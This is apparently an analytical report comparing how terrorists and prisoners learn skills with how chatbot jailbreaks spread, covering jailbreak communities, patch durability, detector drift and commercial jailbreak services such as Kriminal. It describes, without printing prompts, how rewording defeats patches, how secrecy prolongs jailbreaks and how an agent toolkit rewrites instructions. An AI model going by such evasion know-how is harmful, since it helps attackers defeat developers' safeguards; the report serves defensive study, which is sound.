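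This was the case even though the jihadist strategist Abu Mus'ab al-Suri had proposed training at home. In a 1,600-page treatise published in 2005, he argued that followers should stop travelling to camps abroad and that it was necessary "to move the training to every house". He outlined a programme and, as Stenersen describes, recommended manuals that readers could find online. But people learning from manuals alone have no instructor to notice when they misunderstand something.

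Some online jihadists later offered "e-learning courses" to help others learn to make bombs, which Stenersen studied in *'Bomb-making for beginners'* (2013). The courses attracted a lot of interest but few active participants. She took this as a sign of demand that organisers might meet better in future. It could also mean that most people who like the idea of learning to build a bomb don't want to do the work. Both explanations could be true.

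These cases suggest that a manual works when the task is simple or the reader already has most of the skill. Following a jailbreak recipe is usually simple, but adapting one that has stopped working is not.

### Camps and their course papers

Training camps have left unusually good records. After the American attack on the Taliban, the *New York Times* reporters C. J. Chivers and David Rohde examined hundreds of documents from what they called terrorist training schools in Afghanistan. According to Forest, they found students' notebooks, instructors' lesson plans, course outlines, manuals and memoranda, much as one might find at an ordinary military academy.

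Students first learned the history, design and operation of the Kalashnikov rifle, mainly by rote. They went on to heavier weapons and then learned to move in four-man formations like those of American marines. Some also studied demolition. Much of this was techne that a diligent reader could have learned at home. The camps added supervised practice. Videotapes that CNN obtained in 2002 show a mock Western town of canvas and stone on an Afghan hillside, where trainees rehearsed attacks on houses, offices and bridges.

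Besides learning techniques, recruits who lived in isolation at camps came to rely on one another, and Forest thinks this built the trust and commitment that a clandestine organisation needs. This may be one reason groups kept running camps even to teach material that was available in print.

The number of trainees is a poor guide to how many became skilled. At a trial in Hamburg, German police estimated that more than 70,000 militants had received weapons training and religious instruction in al-Qaeda's Afghan camps. The curriculum suggests that most of them learned to fight as infantry, and probably few became expert bomb-makers. Even those with more specialised training could fail at something the camp had not covered. Ahmed Ressam, who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport around New Year's Day 2000, had learned to assemble bombs at the Khaldan camp in Afghanistan, but he grew nervous in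 front of a US customs officer at a ferry port and never reached the airport.

Forest contrasts the Afghan camps with those in Kashmir, where trainees crossed the Indian border and carried out real sabotage. That is presumably better preparation than a canvas town, though the organisers lose more recruits.

A camp needs land and someone powerful who will tolerate it. Libya's leader Muammar Qaddafi opened the country's bases to groups as varied as the IRA, the Basque separatists of ETA and the Japanese Red Army. Egypt had no known camps left after decades of mass arrests. Satellites can detect a camp's firing range, and soldiers can occupy it. In February 1996, NATO troops raided a former ski chalet in Bosnia and found classrooms, an armoury and teaching materials.

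Closing a camp does not undo the training. Pupils of one camp became instructors at the next, sometimes ten years later and thousands of kilometres away. More than a thousand Southeast Asian Muslims may have trained with the Afghan mujahideen in the 1980s, and some returned to join Jemaah Islamiyah and the Philippine group Abu Sayyaf. In 1995 a Saudi veteran of Afghanistan known as Khattab arrived in Chechnya with other veterans, married locally and set up his own camps.

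A jailbreaking course is much harder to spot from the air than a training camp, because it involves no weapons practice. Governments constrained camps mainly by controlling territory, which would have little effect on sessions like those ISIS held in Nigeria.

### Instructors on loan in Mindanao and Colombia

Groups without a training camp can bring in an outside instructor. In *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth*, Kim Cragin, Peter Chalk and their colleagues distinguish four ways a technology reaches a new group: its members watch others use it, they get a description of it, they receive the technology itself, or someone teaches them in person. Whether they then adopt it depends on how complicated it is, whether they can try it without committing much to it, how far they trust the source and how well it fits what they already do.

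In return for safe havens, Jemaah Islamiyah taught Filipino militants in Mindanao to build bombs, including remotely detonated ones and devices meant to kill the people trying to disarm them. RAND credits the training with making the militants more effective and with helping to increase the number of their attacks between 2003 and 2005.

The evidence for such exchanges often comes from one side of a war. In December 2003 the Philippine defence secretary, Eduardo Ermita, cited intelligence reports that 31 Jemaah Islamiyah members were teaching in jungle camps run by commanders of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front. The Front denied this, according to OODA Loop (2003). Links between groups also lapsed. A monograph from the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute describes clear links between Abu Sayyaf and al-Qaeda from 1991, when a veteran of the Afghan war founded the Philippine group, until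 1995, but little tangible evidence of any from then until 2002. An analyst who assumed the links were continuous would have overestimated how much teaching was going on.

The best-known case of emissaries is probably the one in Colombia. In November 1998 President Andrés Pastrana withdrew government forces from a large area in the south of the country so that peace talks could begin with the Marxist guerrillas of the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC). FARC ran this demilitarised zone until early 2002, and foreigners could visit without meeting a Colombian soldier.

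According to RAND, members of the Provisional IRA went to Colombia to train FARC in guerrilla tactics, remote detonation and the use of a mortar the IRA had developed. The two organisations had little in common ideologically. FARC reportedly paid in cash, and the IRA got a large, empty place to test its own weapons, which was hard to find in Ireland. FARC's ability to fight in cities improved in 2001.

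On August 11 of that year, Colombian authorities arrested three Irishmen at Bogotá airport who had come from the zone and were travelling on false passports. The men said they had gone there to study the peace process, and the IRA denied sending anyone to train or cooperate with FARC. The prosecution relied heavily on former guerrillas who said they had seen the training, and on tests that found traces of explosives. The defence challenged the tests and produced evidence that some of the men had been elsewhere on the dates the witnesses gave. In April 2004 a judge acquitted all three of training FARC and convicted them only of using false passports. An appeal court reversed the acquittal that December and sentenced them to 17 years, but by then they had disappeared. They resurfaced in Ireland in August 2005 and never served the sentence.

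It is therefore disputed whether these three men taught anyone, and how much FARC learned from any Irish instructors. FARC also had other teachers and decades of its own experience. Vietnam had trained some FARC members directly in 1990, and other Colombian guerrillas passed on what they had learned in Cuba and El Salvador. An improvement in the year of the arrests fits RAND's account, but the guerrillas could also have finally got good at something they had worked on for ten years.

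The exchange is still a useful example of why groups lend out their experts. Jackson told reporters in 2007 that in most of the cases RAND studied, both groups gained some operational benefit, and that this usually drove the relationship more than shared philosophies or goals. If the same holds for jailbreaks, a group that can offer money or refuge might attract visiting experts who despise its politics.

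According to RAND, counterterrorism analysts tend to watch people with chemical, biological or nuclear skills, but the valuable experts in Mindanao and Colombia knew conventional explosives, and their movements between groups gave a clue to where the threat would grow.

### What drug traffickers do differently

Kenney studied drug smuggling before he studied terrorism. Jackson's team credit him with having already applied theories of organisational learning to cartels, and his book *From Pablo to Osama* (2007) compared Colombian traffickers with al-Qaeda. He argued that both engage in "competitive adaptation" with the authorities. When the police learn to detect a smuggling method, for example, the smugglers change it, and the police learn again. Colombian and American agencies broke up the large Medellín and Cali organisations in the 1990s, but many smaller groups carried on the trade, and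 experienced traffickers found new partners.

Repetition gives smugglers a great advantage over terrorists as learners. A trafficker may send dozens of shipments a year and can stay in business after losing some. Each time one is seized, he learns something about what customs officers look for, and a newcomer can pick up the trade by working alongside someone experienced. Written instructions are a liability because the police may read them. A suicide bomber gets no second attempt, and even a group that survives its attacks may carry out only a few a year.

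Jailbreaking looks much more like smuggling in this respect. Attempts take little effort, most failures have no consequences, and the other side keeps changing its defences. Skill should therefore build up quickly in anyone who tries often, and survive the loss of any particular group. But traffickers earn a steady income by staying in practice, while a militant group may lose interest in jailbreaks once it has the answers it wanted.

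### How long adoption took

Few of these histories come with reliable dates for the first lesson, but some of them allow a rough estimate.

| Case | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRA mortars | November 1984: an attack with one mortar tube, possibly a rehearsal | February 1985: an attack with nine kills nine police officers at Newry | 3 months |
| Khattab in Chechnya | 1995: veterans arrive and begin to help local fighters | 1996: Russian forces withdraw | About 1 year |
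| Jemaah Islamiyah bombings | December 2000: almost half of 38 bombs fail | October 2002: the Bali bombings kill 202 people | About 22 months |
| IRA and FARC | November 1998 at the earliest, if the training took place in the zone | 2001: FARC's urban fighting improves | At most 3 years |

The IRA's three months look quick because the group had been building mortars for years. Jemaah Islamiyah had to improve a skill its members were still bad at. It held reviews after its operations, relied on a few master bomb-makers and, as RAND notes, had help from al-Qaeda. The Chechen figure is the hardest to interpret, because Khattab's men joined a war already under way and local fighters did most of the fighting.

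ISWAP went from its first AI training to a dedicated unit in two years or less, which is within the same range. But bomb-makers and mortar crews spent much of their time obtaining materials, building things and recovering from accidents, none of which a jailbreaker has to do. If the Nigerian factions still needed a year or more, the delay probably came from finding trustworthy people, bringing them together and persuading commanders that the tool was worth using. The group would not have to repeat those steps after a patch, so a second jailbreak should spread through it far faster than the first did.

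Early failures are also a poor reason for confidence. *VNSAs as Deadly Early Adopters* (2021), by the consultancy Valens Global, describes a typical course for violent non-state actors (VNSAs) that take up a new technology. Their first attempts often go badly and may look amateurish, but they keep adjusting until their success rate rises sharply. Technology companies and governments respond in earnest only after that, and Valens Global considers the outcome of the resulting contest uncertain. The model is based on two case studies of groups that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many others gave up.

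### Whether remote teaching has caught up

Kenney and Stenersen wrote mostly about documents, web forums and fairly crude online courses, so their conclusions may be out of date. A learner can now watch a high-quality video, talk to an instructor over an encrypted connection or question a chatbot at any hour, and each of these offers something a manual lacked.

Video helps with whatever is visible, such as how someone holds a tool or how long a step takes. Collins's laser builders would have seen from a video that the electrodes did not need precise machining. But a viewer can't learn from a video what he is doing wrong. Perhaps for that reason, people who learn online often seem to do so to supplement other training. *Are U.S. Based Jihadi Inspired Terrorists Transitioning Away from Physical Training Camps*, a master's thesis on American cases from 2001 to 2016, describes the terrorists'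 online learning as self-directed and supplemental.

Live coaching is a more serious challenge to Kenney's argument, because a coach can correct mistakes. In 2017 an ISIS operative in Syria guided two brothers in Sydney by encrypted message and had bomb parts sent to them by air cargo. The brothers planned to get the bomb onto an airliner, and one of them took it to the airport before they abandoned the attempt. Police arrested them two weeks later, after a tip from foreign intelligence. Neither brother had been to a camp. Remote instruction brought them close to an attack, but they also needed the parts they were sent.

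The arrest also illustrates the risk of learning this way. Intelligence agencies have a chance to intercept messages that cross a border, but not a conversation in a forest. In *Network Technologies for Networked Terrorists* (2007), Bruce Don and colleagues at RAND judged that security services would probably gain more from exploiting terrorists' use of such technology than from trying to stop them using it. Stronger encryption has since made that use harder to exploit, but an instructor who is online every day still leaves more traces than one who visits once.

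A chatbot fixes the worst defect of a manual because the reader can ask it questions. Boko Haram's bomb-makers reportedly valued being able to do this. A user can now also send a photograph of the problem, so the old objection that a machine cannot see what the learner is doing is much weaker. But a chatbot still depends on the learner to show it the right thing, while an experienced teacher in the workshop might notice a fault that the pupil had never thought to mention.

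For physical skills, Kenney's argument is weaker than it was in 2010 but still has some force. It was never very strong for jailbreaking, because everything a jailbreaker does happens on a screen, and an instructor can show practically all of it to a pupil in another country by sharing that screen.

This makes it slightly puzzling that ISIS sent trainers to Nigeria when it was also teaching online, since the technique itself is very unlikely to have required the trip. The trainers also delivered equipment and could judge in person whom to trust, and commanders who saw the chatbot work may have been more willing to adopt it.

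## Statistical studies of how militants and offenders learn from each other

Case histories mostly cover groups that learned something. To judge how much a teacher mattered, researchers must also count groups that had no teacher and groups that had one but changed nothing. Political scientists have tried this with militants, and economists have done it more rigorously with prisoners.

All of these studies have to deal with selection. Two people who meet and later behave alike may have learned from each other, or they may have met because they were already alike. A group that has decided to adopt a new weapon will look for someone who knows how to use it, so an outsider who sees only the contact and the later attack could easily conclude that the contact caused the decision.

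### Which groups adopted suicide attacks

In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz asked why some militant groups took up suicide attacks when most did not. A bomb costs about $150 by one estimate he cites, so a lack of money stopped hardly any groups. The difficulty is organisational, because a group has to find people willing to kill themselves, train them differently from its other members and then replace them.

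Horowitz began with 823 groups active between 1968 and July 2006. He kept the 233 that had made more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks. He then applied logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same.

A strong link to al-Qaeda multiplied a group's odds of adopting suicide attacks by about six and a half, after allowing for the group's aims and for whether it came from Lebanon, Israel or wartime Iraq. The sample is small, and any multiple from about 1.5 to 29 would fit the data. Each additional year of a group's age lowered its odds by about 5 percent, and nearly all of that effect came from religious groups. Non-religious groups seldom adopted the tactic at any age. In Horowitz's model, a religious group has a 50 to 60 percent chance of adopting it in the group's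 first five years, 27 percent at fifteen years and 15 percent at twenty-two.

He attributes the age effect to experts in established groups, whose standing depends on the older methods. The Provisional IRA, for example, judged its operations partly by whether its members escaped safely, which made it unlikely to adopt a tactic that required them to die. He suggests that religion mattered because it connected groups across borders.

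Both findings have problems. The data record whether a group had a strong link to al-Qaeda, but not whether the link came before the group's first suicide attack. Horowitz concedes that some groups may have decided to use suicide attacks before seeking help, but argues that they would not have needed help unless there was something to learn. That is a good reason to think know-how mattered, but it leaves open how many of these groups would have carried out suicide attacks without al-Qaeda's help.

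The measure of age is weaker still. Horowitz counted every group's age up to 2006, whenever it adopted. Hezbollah therefore counts as 24 years old, although it made its first suicide attack in the year it began. In practice the variable measures a group's starting date, and groups that started late did so when suicide attacks were already common. (Horowitz did check how old groups were when they adopted, and many of the early adopters were young too.)

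Other researchers doubt his explanation. Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations* (2014), corrected what they saw as flaws in his research design and concluded that the evidence on suicide attacks does not support his theory. They think groups adopted the tactic when they needed a way to overcome an enemy with better technology. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international history and security, they added that a group's size predicts its flexibility better than its age does. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* attributes the difference in adoption partly to collectivism, a cultural trait. If that is right, two groups could adopt the same tactic without either learning it from the other.

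Ties to earlier adopters probably helped, since nearly every group that adopted was at least indirectly connected to one that already had. How much they helped is very uncertain, and the age effect may not be real.

### How fast suicide attacks spread

Horowitz also gives the year in which each of 40 groups first used the tactic, which is enough for a rough estimate of speed.

| By the end of | Groups that had used suicide attacks |
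|---|---|
| 1985 | 3 |
| 1989 | 5 |
| 1995 | 9 |
| 1999 | 12 |
| 2001 | 13 |
| 2003 | 22 |
| 2005 | 38 |
| July 2006 | 40 |

The total took about eight years to double in the 1990s, but less than three years to double after 2001. Half of the 40 groups had adopted the tactic by 2003, 21 years after Hezbollah's first attack.

The 1983 attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut made suicide bombing famous, so ignorance of the tactic cannot explain its slow start. In Horowitz's map of the links between groups, the Palestinian groups, the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka and al-Qaeda all learned from Hezbollah. Al-Qaeda then became the source for jihadist groups around the world, which is one likely reason for the later surge. But new groups also formed after the invasion of Iraq, so part of the rise may reflect more groups rather than faster learning. The table also omits groups that tried and failed,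 as FARC reportedly did.

### Plots with and without a veteran

A group can also gain know-how from a member who has already used it. Thomas Hegghammer, in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2013), collected data on 106 jihadist plots in Europe, North America and Australia between 1990 and 2010, including those the police stopped. In 49 of them, at least one plotter had fought or trained abroad.

Veterans made up about a quarter of the 401 plotters, but nearly half of the plots included at least one. The plotters carried out 29 percent of the plots that included a veteran and 18 percent of those that did not. Sixteen percent of the plots with a veteran led to at least one death, compared with 7 percent of the rest.

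These are raw rates based on only eight deadly plots with a veteran and four without. If two of those eight had not included a veteran, the rates would have been 13 and 10 percent. Reporters and investigators also look more closely into the past of someone who has killed people than someone the police arrested early, so they are more likely to discover that a successful attacker had been abroad. Hegghammer notes that an earlier count by Marc Sageman, covering 60 plots, also found that a veteran doubled the chance of an attack going ahead. The two lists probably share many plots, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

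Police informers may also distort the comparison. According to another count Hegghammer cites, the authorities had largely created or greatly assisted 24 of 50 American plots. Such plots were very unlikely to kill anyone, so if most of them involved no veteran, counting them would make amateurs look less capable than they were.

Hegghammer found little sign that people went abroad to train for attacks they already planned to carry out at home. Of the 107 veterans in his data, 45 had said they were leaving to join a foreign insurgency, and only two had said they wanted training for an attack at home. The motives of the rest are unknown. However, people who volunteer for a war may be bolder or more capable to begin with, and commanders abroad may send home the most promising recruits. His comparison cannot separate these selection effects from anything the veterans learned.

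Even if the veteran effect is real, it might come from veterans' influence on others rather than their skill. Hegghammer thinks veterans also had the authority to persuade hesitant friends that an attack at home was legitimate. A group with fewer doubts may be more likely to go through with its plan, even if its bombs are poorly made.

### What young offenders learned in custody

Prisons allow a better test because inmates don't choose who else is serving time, and that group keeps changing as sentences begin and end. Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen (2007), in *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars*, studied 8,216 offenders aged seventeen or younger who left 169 juvenile facilities in Florida between July 1997 and June 1999. Two-thirds of them faced a new criminal charge within a year.

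Florida did not assign these offenders at random, so a comparison between facilities would mostly have shown that it sent similar people to similar places. Bayer and his colleagues instead compared people within the same facility. Two burglars who arrive six months apart will meet different inmates, and the difference is mainly a matter of timing. In simplified form, their equation for each type of crime was:

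*R* = β₀ × *E* × *P* + β₁ × (1 − *E*) × *P* + facility effects + other characteristics

*R* is 1 if the offender faces a new charge for that crime within a year and 0 otherwise. *E* is 1 if the offender already had a record of that crime. *P* is the share of fellow inmates with such a record, weighted by the days each spent with the offender. β₀ measures how much those inmates influence someone experienced in the crime, and β₁ measures how much they influence a novice. The facility effects remove lasting differences between institutions, separately for experienced offenders and novices.

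β₀ was 0.19 for burglary. An increase of one standard deviation in *P*, or 16 percentage points, raised an experienced burglar's chance of a new burglary charge from 13.6 to 16.6 percent. A similar increase raised the chance for serious drug offences from 28.5 to 31.6 percent. The researchers also found an effect for petty theft, minor drug offences, aggravated assault and serious sex offences, but not for the other four crimes. They found no effect for novices in any of the ten crimes they examined.

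They checked whether timing was close to random. Within a facility, an offender's background was almost unrelated to the backgrounds of the inmates he or she met, but across facilities the two were strongly related. In a simpler study, selection would therefore have looked like learning.

Damm and Gorinas (2020), in *Prison as a Criminal School*, applied a similar method in Denmark. They studied first-time prisoners aged 18 to 21, a sample of 1,928 people according to Benevit's *How do peer effects in prisons impact recidivism among former inmates?* They too found that inmates did not pick up new kinds of crime. Experienced offenders became more likely to repeat drug crimes, theft, burglary, dealing in stolen goods, threats and vandalism after serving time with others who had committed the same crime. Damm and Gorinas point out that most of these crimes need skill, planning or contacts, or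 work better in a group. Offenders with a history of violence or robbery were less likely to repeat those crimes after serving time with similar offenders.

The Danish effects were small. In a working version of the study, Damm and Gorinas (2016) estimated that a one standard deviation increase in exposure raised the chance of a repeat offence by 1 or 2 percent, depending on the crime. They tried many definitions of an inmate's peers. With the simplest definition, only drug offences and threats showed an increase, and the results for theft and vandalism appeared only after they narrowed the group. Some of those results may be due to chance. The drug finding is the most reliable because the effect held for most of the definitions and lasted at least three years after release.

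Newer work casts some doubt on the idea that novices learn nothing. *Peer Effects in Prison* (Johnsen and Khoury, 2024) describes a French study of cellmates by Arnaud Philippe. One more cellmate convicted of a drug or property crime made an inmate more likely to commit that type of crime later, whether or not the inmate had done so before. Cellmates spend far more time together than people who live in the same building, so novices may be able to learn but need closer teaching.

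Another weakness of all this research is that researchers can count arrests, charges or convictions, but not crimes. In Denmark, the police solved only about a fifth of reported crimes in the years around the study. An inmate who had learned to avoid arrest would look the same in the records as one who had given up crime.

### Skills, contacts and attitudes

Random timing addresses selection bias, but it does not show how the inmates influenced each other. They may have taught each other techniques, introduced each other to useful people or made crime seem more normal.

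Johnsen and Khoury have the best evidence on contacts. Using data on 141,018 stays in 56 Norwegian prisons, they compared pairs of inmates whose stays overlapped with pairs who entered the same prison within about four months of each other's stay but never met. Overlapping made a pair 38 percent more likely to later offend together. A one standard deviation increase in the other inmates' experience also raised the number of an inmate's later charges by 6 percent. They read the results as a hint that inmates gain more from new contacts than from new skills.

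Joint crimes cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the Danish data, only 2 percent of the young prisoners were later convicted together with a former fellow inmate. Someone can also give a friend the name of a buyer for stolen goods without taking part in the theft, and court records would not show that help.

Stevenson (2017), in *Breaking Bad*, found evidence that young offenders pick up attitudes from each other. Young people in custody committed more crime after release if they had been held with aggressive peers from unstable homes. This was true even after she allowed for the peers' criminal experience and gang membership, and in places where the young people were unlikely to meet again. Skills or contacts therefore seem unlikely to explain it.

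These distinctions matter for jailbreaks because a developer's patch can make a technique useless but doesn't affect friendships or anyone's willingness to build a weapon.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

The importance of ties is the finding most likely to carry over to jailbreaking, because it appears both in the study of militant groups, where selection is a serious problem, and in the prison studies, where selection is much less of a problem. A group in touch with experienced jailbreakers should therefore learn sooner than an isolated group with the same aims. Al-Qaeda's role in spreading suicide attacks suggests that a well-connected teacher also matters more than an equally skilled one who works alone. Ties matter less for recipes, which can spread through public forums.

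Prior experience probably matters in a similar way for jailbreaking. Someone who already tests the limits of chatbots would probably gain more from a week with an expert than someone who had never tried. But following a recipe requires no such experience, so the prison results are no reason to expect beginners to stay harmless once a working recipe becomes available.

The finding about age seems not to apply to AI, and may even reverse. Boko Haram was about twenty years old when its factions began their AI training, and both had AI units within roughly two years. The reason may be that, as Horowitz argues, older groups struggle with innovations that disrupt how they work but are often better than new groups at improving what they already do. A chatbot that helps a bomb-maker build a better bomb improves existing work without threatening the bomb-maker's position.

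Whether or not veterans made plots deadlier, Hegghammer's figures show that they were spread thinly. They made up a quarter of the plotters, but nearly half of the plots included at least one. Skilled jailbreakers could be spread even more thinly, since a unit like Boko Haram's answers questions for the whole group.

These rates do not carry over to jailbreaking, so estimates of how fast jailbreaks spread have to come from watching jailbreakers. The pace at which suicide attacks spread depended on finding people willing to die, and each attempt lost the group a member, whereas someone whose jailbreak fails loses almost nothing. Small commercial drones would make a closer comparison, since a group can buy one and practise with it safely, though even a drone takes time to obtain and can crash. The prison estimates are no better as a guide to speed, because they measure how much more often people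 offended after months together, not how long they took to learn. A developer that patches a hosted model does roughly the equivalent of changing every lock in the country in a week, and burglars face no such opponent.

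## Jailbreaks observed in online communities and criminal markets

People who jailbreak chatbots have often posted their methods publicly, with dates. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts, the texts that users type into a chatbot, from ChatGPT's first year. The prompts came from Reddit, six servers on the chat service Discord, three websites and two public datasets. The platforms' users had labeled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

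Developers have since replaced the models in that study, so its success rates don't describe current models. The habits of the people who shared the prompts have probably changed less than the models.

### The first year of public jailbreaks

Most of the contributors were amateurs. Between December 2022 and December 2023, 803 accounts shared jailbreaks, and 632 of them shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average, so a few percent of the accounts may have supplied nearly a fifth of the prompts. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days. Its operator, who had skill as well as ready-made prompts, moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

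Shen and colleagues identified variants of the same prompt by counting the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into every other. An algorithm then grouped similar prompts into 131 clusters, which the researchers call "communities", meaning groups of related texts rather than people. About nine in ten clusters stayed small. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in a small cluster, which disappeared after 42 days, while the larger clusters lasted 208 days and reached seven of the places the researchers were watching.

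Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on what works, which is probably part of the explanation. But a cluster that lasts longer also has more time to gain variants, and one that first appeared in November 2023 could not have been observed for 208 days because the data end in December.

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites that collect them 23 days later on average. A developer that read Reddit every day would often have had about three weeks to patch a jailbreak before those sites offered it to a wider public. The average leaves out clusters that never reached a website, so it describes only jailbreaks that spread that far. The earliest large cluster began on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and variants appeared on Discord and elsewhere on Reddit about a month later.

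From September 2023, however, the websites supplied more than three-quarters of new jailbreak prompts, and several clusters of prompts started there. Some users had begun to publish a jailbreak and a model together as a service, so visitors no longer had to copy a prompt.

### Why prompts from Discord spread slowly

People join a Discord server through an invitation link, and what they write there does not normally show up in a web search. Clusters that began on Discord took longer to reach other platforms. One that the researchers named "Anarchy" first appeared on April 3, 2023, and took 109 days to reach a website and 142 to reach Reddit. The researchers also found comments in which Discord members explicitly asked one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

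The last "Anarchy" prompt in the data dates from September 9, 17 days after the cluster reached Reddit. The timing is consistent with the publicity having led to a patch, but members could also have moved on to something newer.

Secrecy makes a jailbreak last longer but limits who can use it. Twenty-two accounts shared "Anarchy" prompts. If only those 22 people had known the jailbreak, all from the first day, they would have had about 2,400 person-days of access before it reached a website. A public post that reached 500 people would exceed that in five days. The true figure for Discord was probably higher, because the servers were among the largest on their subject and many members read without posting.

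The comments are good evidence of why these members kept quiet, but weak evidence of how common such secrecy was, because a group that kept its secret completely would not appear in the data.

### Staying online and still working

Five of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded at least 95 percent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days. The researchers ran their main tests on versions of the two models that OpenAI had frozen in March 2023. A prompt could succeed on those versions long after it had stopped working on the ones the public was using, so the study does not establish that the earliest prompt worked for 240 days.

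They also tried 55 prompts from the large clusters on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on November 6, 2023. The success rate fell below 10 percent for 39 of them. The update presumably didn't make any of the 55 prompts harder to find. It is unclear from this test when each prompt stopped working, because earlier updates may already have blocked some of them.

The patch was also shallow. The most effective prompts still succeeded 48 percent of the time on the new version, and changing a tenth of their words raised that to 86 percent. A beginner can reword a text, so a recipe may survive a narrow patch even among people who have no idea why it works. (Success in these tests meant that the model answered the question, whether or not the answer was any good. Some of the questions concerned legal advice or political campaigning, which the models often answered with no jailbreak at all.)

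More recent counts suggest that old jailbreaks now stop working sooner. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* tested its catalogue on successive Anthropic models and reports that 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. If the catalogue was the same each time, three in ten of those that worked on Opus 4.7 had stopped working by Opus 4.8, and more than nine in ten by Fable 5. The count of 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before testing was complete.

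### How quickly a detector goes stale

Developers also need to know how fast jailbreaks change, because a classifier trained on old ones may miss new ones. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using data from February to December 2023. AI companies do not share their users' conversations, so the researchers reconstructed which jailbreaks people were likely to be using each day.

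Their main source was JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on whether a jailbreak worked. The site is no longer maintained, but the Internet Archive had kept 188 usable snapshots of it. From these the researchers estimated *v*ᵢ, the upvotes minus the downvotes for jailbreak *i*, on each day, for 76 jailbreaks. They then simulated two kinds of user:

- novices, who choose jailbreak *i* with probability *v*ᵢ / Σ*v*, because they find whatever is already popular
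- experienced users, who choose it with probability *v*ᵢ′ / Σ*v*′, where *v*ᵢ′ is the rate at which it is gaining votes, because they follow what is new

Negative values count as zero. Ten draws a day, half from each kind of user, gave 3,000 jailbreak attempts. The researchers added 900 hand-checked attempts, mostly from Shen and colleagues' collection, and 19,650 harmless requests from real conversations.

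A detector trained on the first month of data and not updated missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5 percent nine months later. The misses are unlikely to be spread evenly across prompts, since a prompt that gets past the detector once will probably get past it for everyone who copies it.

Retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. When set to flag one harmless request in a thousand, the detector missed about 4 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period without retraining, and 0.3 percent with weekly retraining. Each week the detector labelled the latest prompts itself, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels. This worked as well as having people label everything, provided the detector started with a full month of human-labelled data. When it started with only a week's worth, it mislabelled too many early prompts, and later versions were trained on those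 mistakes.

The method works only if jailbreaks change gradually. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were not in its training data. Of the attempts that had drawn a harmful answer, it caught only 10 percent of one kind and 14 percent of the other. A second system caught 51 and 79 percent. It separated the suspected jailbreak from the user's question, tried it with ten other harmful questions, and checked whether it drew harmful answers to those too. A developer could use a slower check like this to find new jailbreaks and add them to the fast detector's training data.

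Three things suggest that real jailbreaks change faster than these. A website that ranks prompts by votes keeps old favourites at the top, so the simulated novices go on choosing them even if they have stopped working. The researchers also dropped all data from before the day each jailbreak gained the most votes, which removes the early period when only a few people know it. Finally, they assumed that nobody was designing jailbreaks to get past the detector. That may have been roughly true of hobbyists in 2023, but it is a poor assumption about people who earn a living from jailbreaks.

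### From a free tutorial to a product

Jailbreaks now have an established market. Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a threat intelligence company, said in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He thought people used X mainly for promotion, though he called that a subjective impression.

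A Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim quickly went from teaching jailbreaks to selling them. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes his first post on a cybercrime forum, a free tutorial with six techniques for getting Anthropic's Claude Opus to write malware. Trim said he was new to the forum and wanted to earn trust. Another user replied in technical detail and confirmed the methods worked.

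On June 21, 2026, Trim returned with a product that scans websites for security weaknesses. It combined fourteen ordinary hacking tools with a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5, an open-weight model that wrote the reports. The first fifty testers got free access, and Trim was looking for partners to help make money from the product. Maor dates the tutorial to March 13, 100 days earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* dates it to March 31, 82 days earlier, which better fits Maor's phrase "nearly three months".

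Readers of the tutorial had to learn at least which technique to try when another failed. Users of the product don't need to know it contains a jailbreak. They enter a web address and, according to the advertisement, get a report in under ten minutes.

Maor emphasizes Trim's claim to have adapted a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Maor argues that an attacker who knows the exact wording of the rules can work around each of them. The leak is probably less important than Maor suggests, because refusal training and classifiers do not depend on the system prompt, and Trim was using one model's instructions to attack another. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic has not confirmed that the Fable 5 prompt Pliny the Liberator published is genuine.

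Other sellers give the jailbreak away and make their money from another product. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) describes a free package that jailbreaks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and makes it advertise a paid service that passes users' requests on to AI models. The security company Check Point, which analysed the package, thinks it exists mainly to bring customers to that service. Between July 10 and early November 2026, other users made 77 copies of the project on a code-sharing site, and someone had also built it into a separate tool. Anyone who installs such a package lets a stranger rewrite the agent's instructions, which could do more harm than showing advertisements.

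### Kriminal and its rented models

Kriminal, a chatbot service that anyone can find through Google, advertises an AI with no filters. It costs $12.99 to $99 a month and includes tools for tracing people and writing attack code. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) dates the research that exposed it to August 19, 2026.

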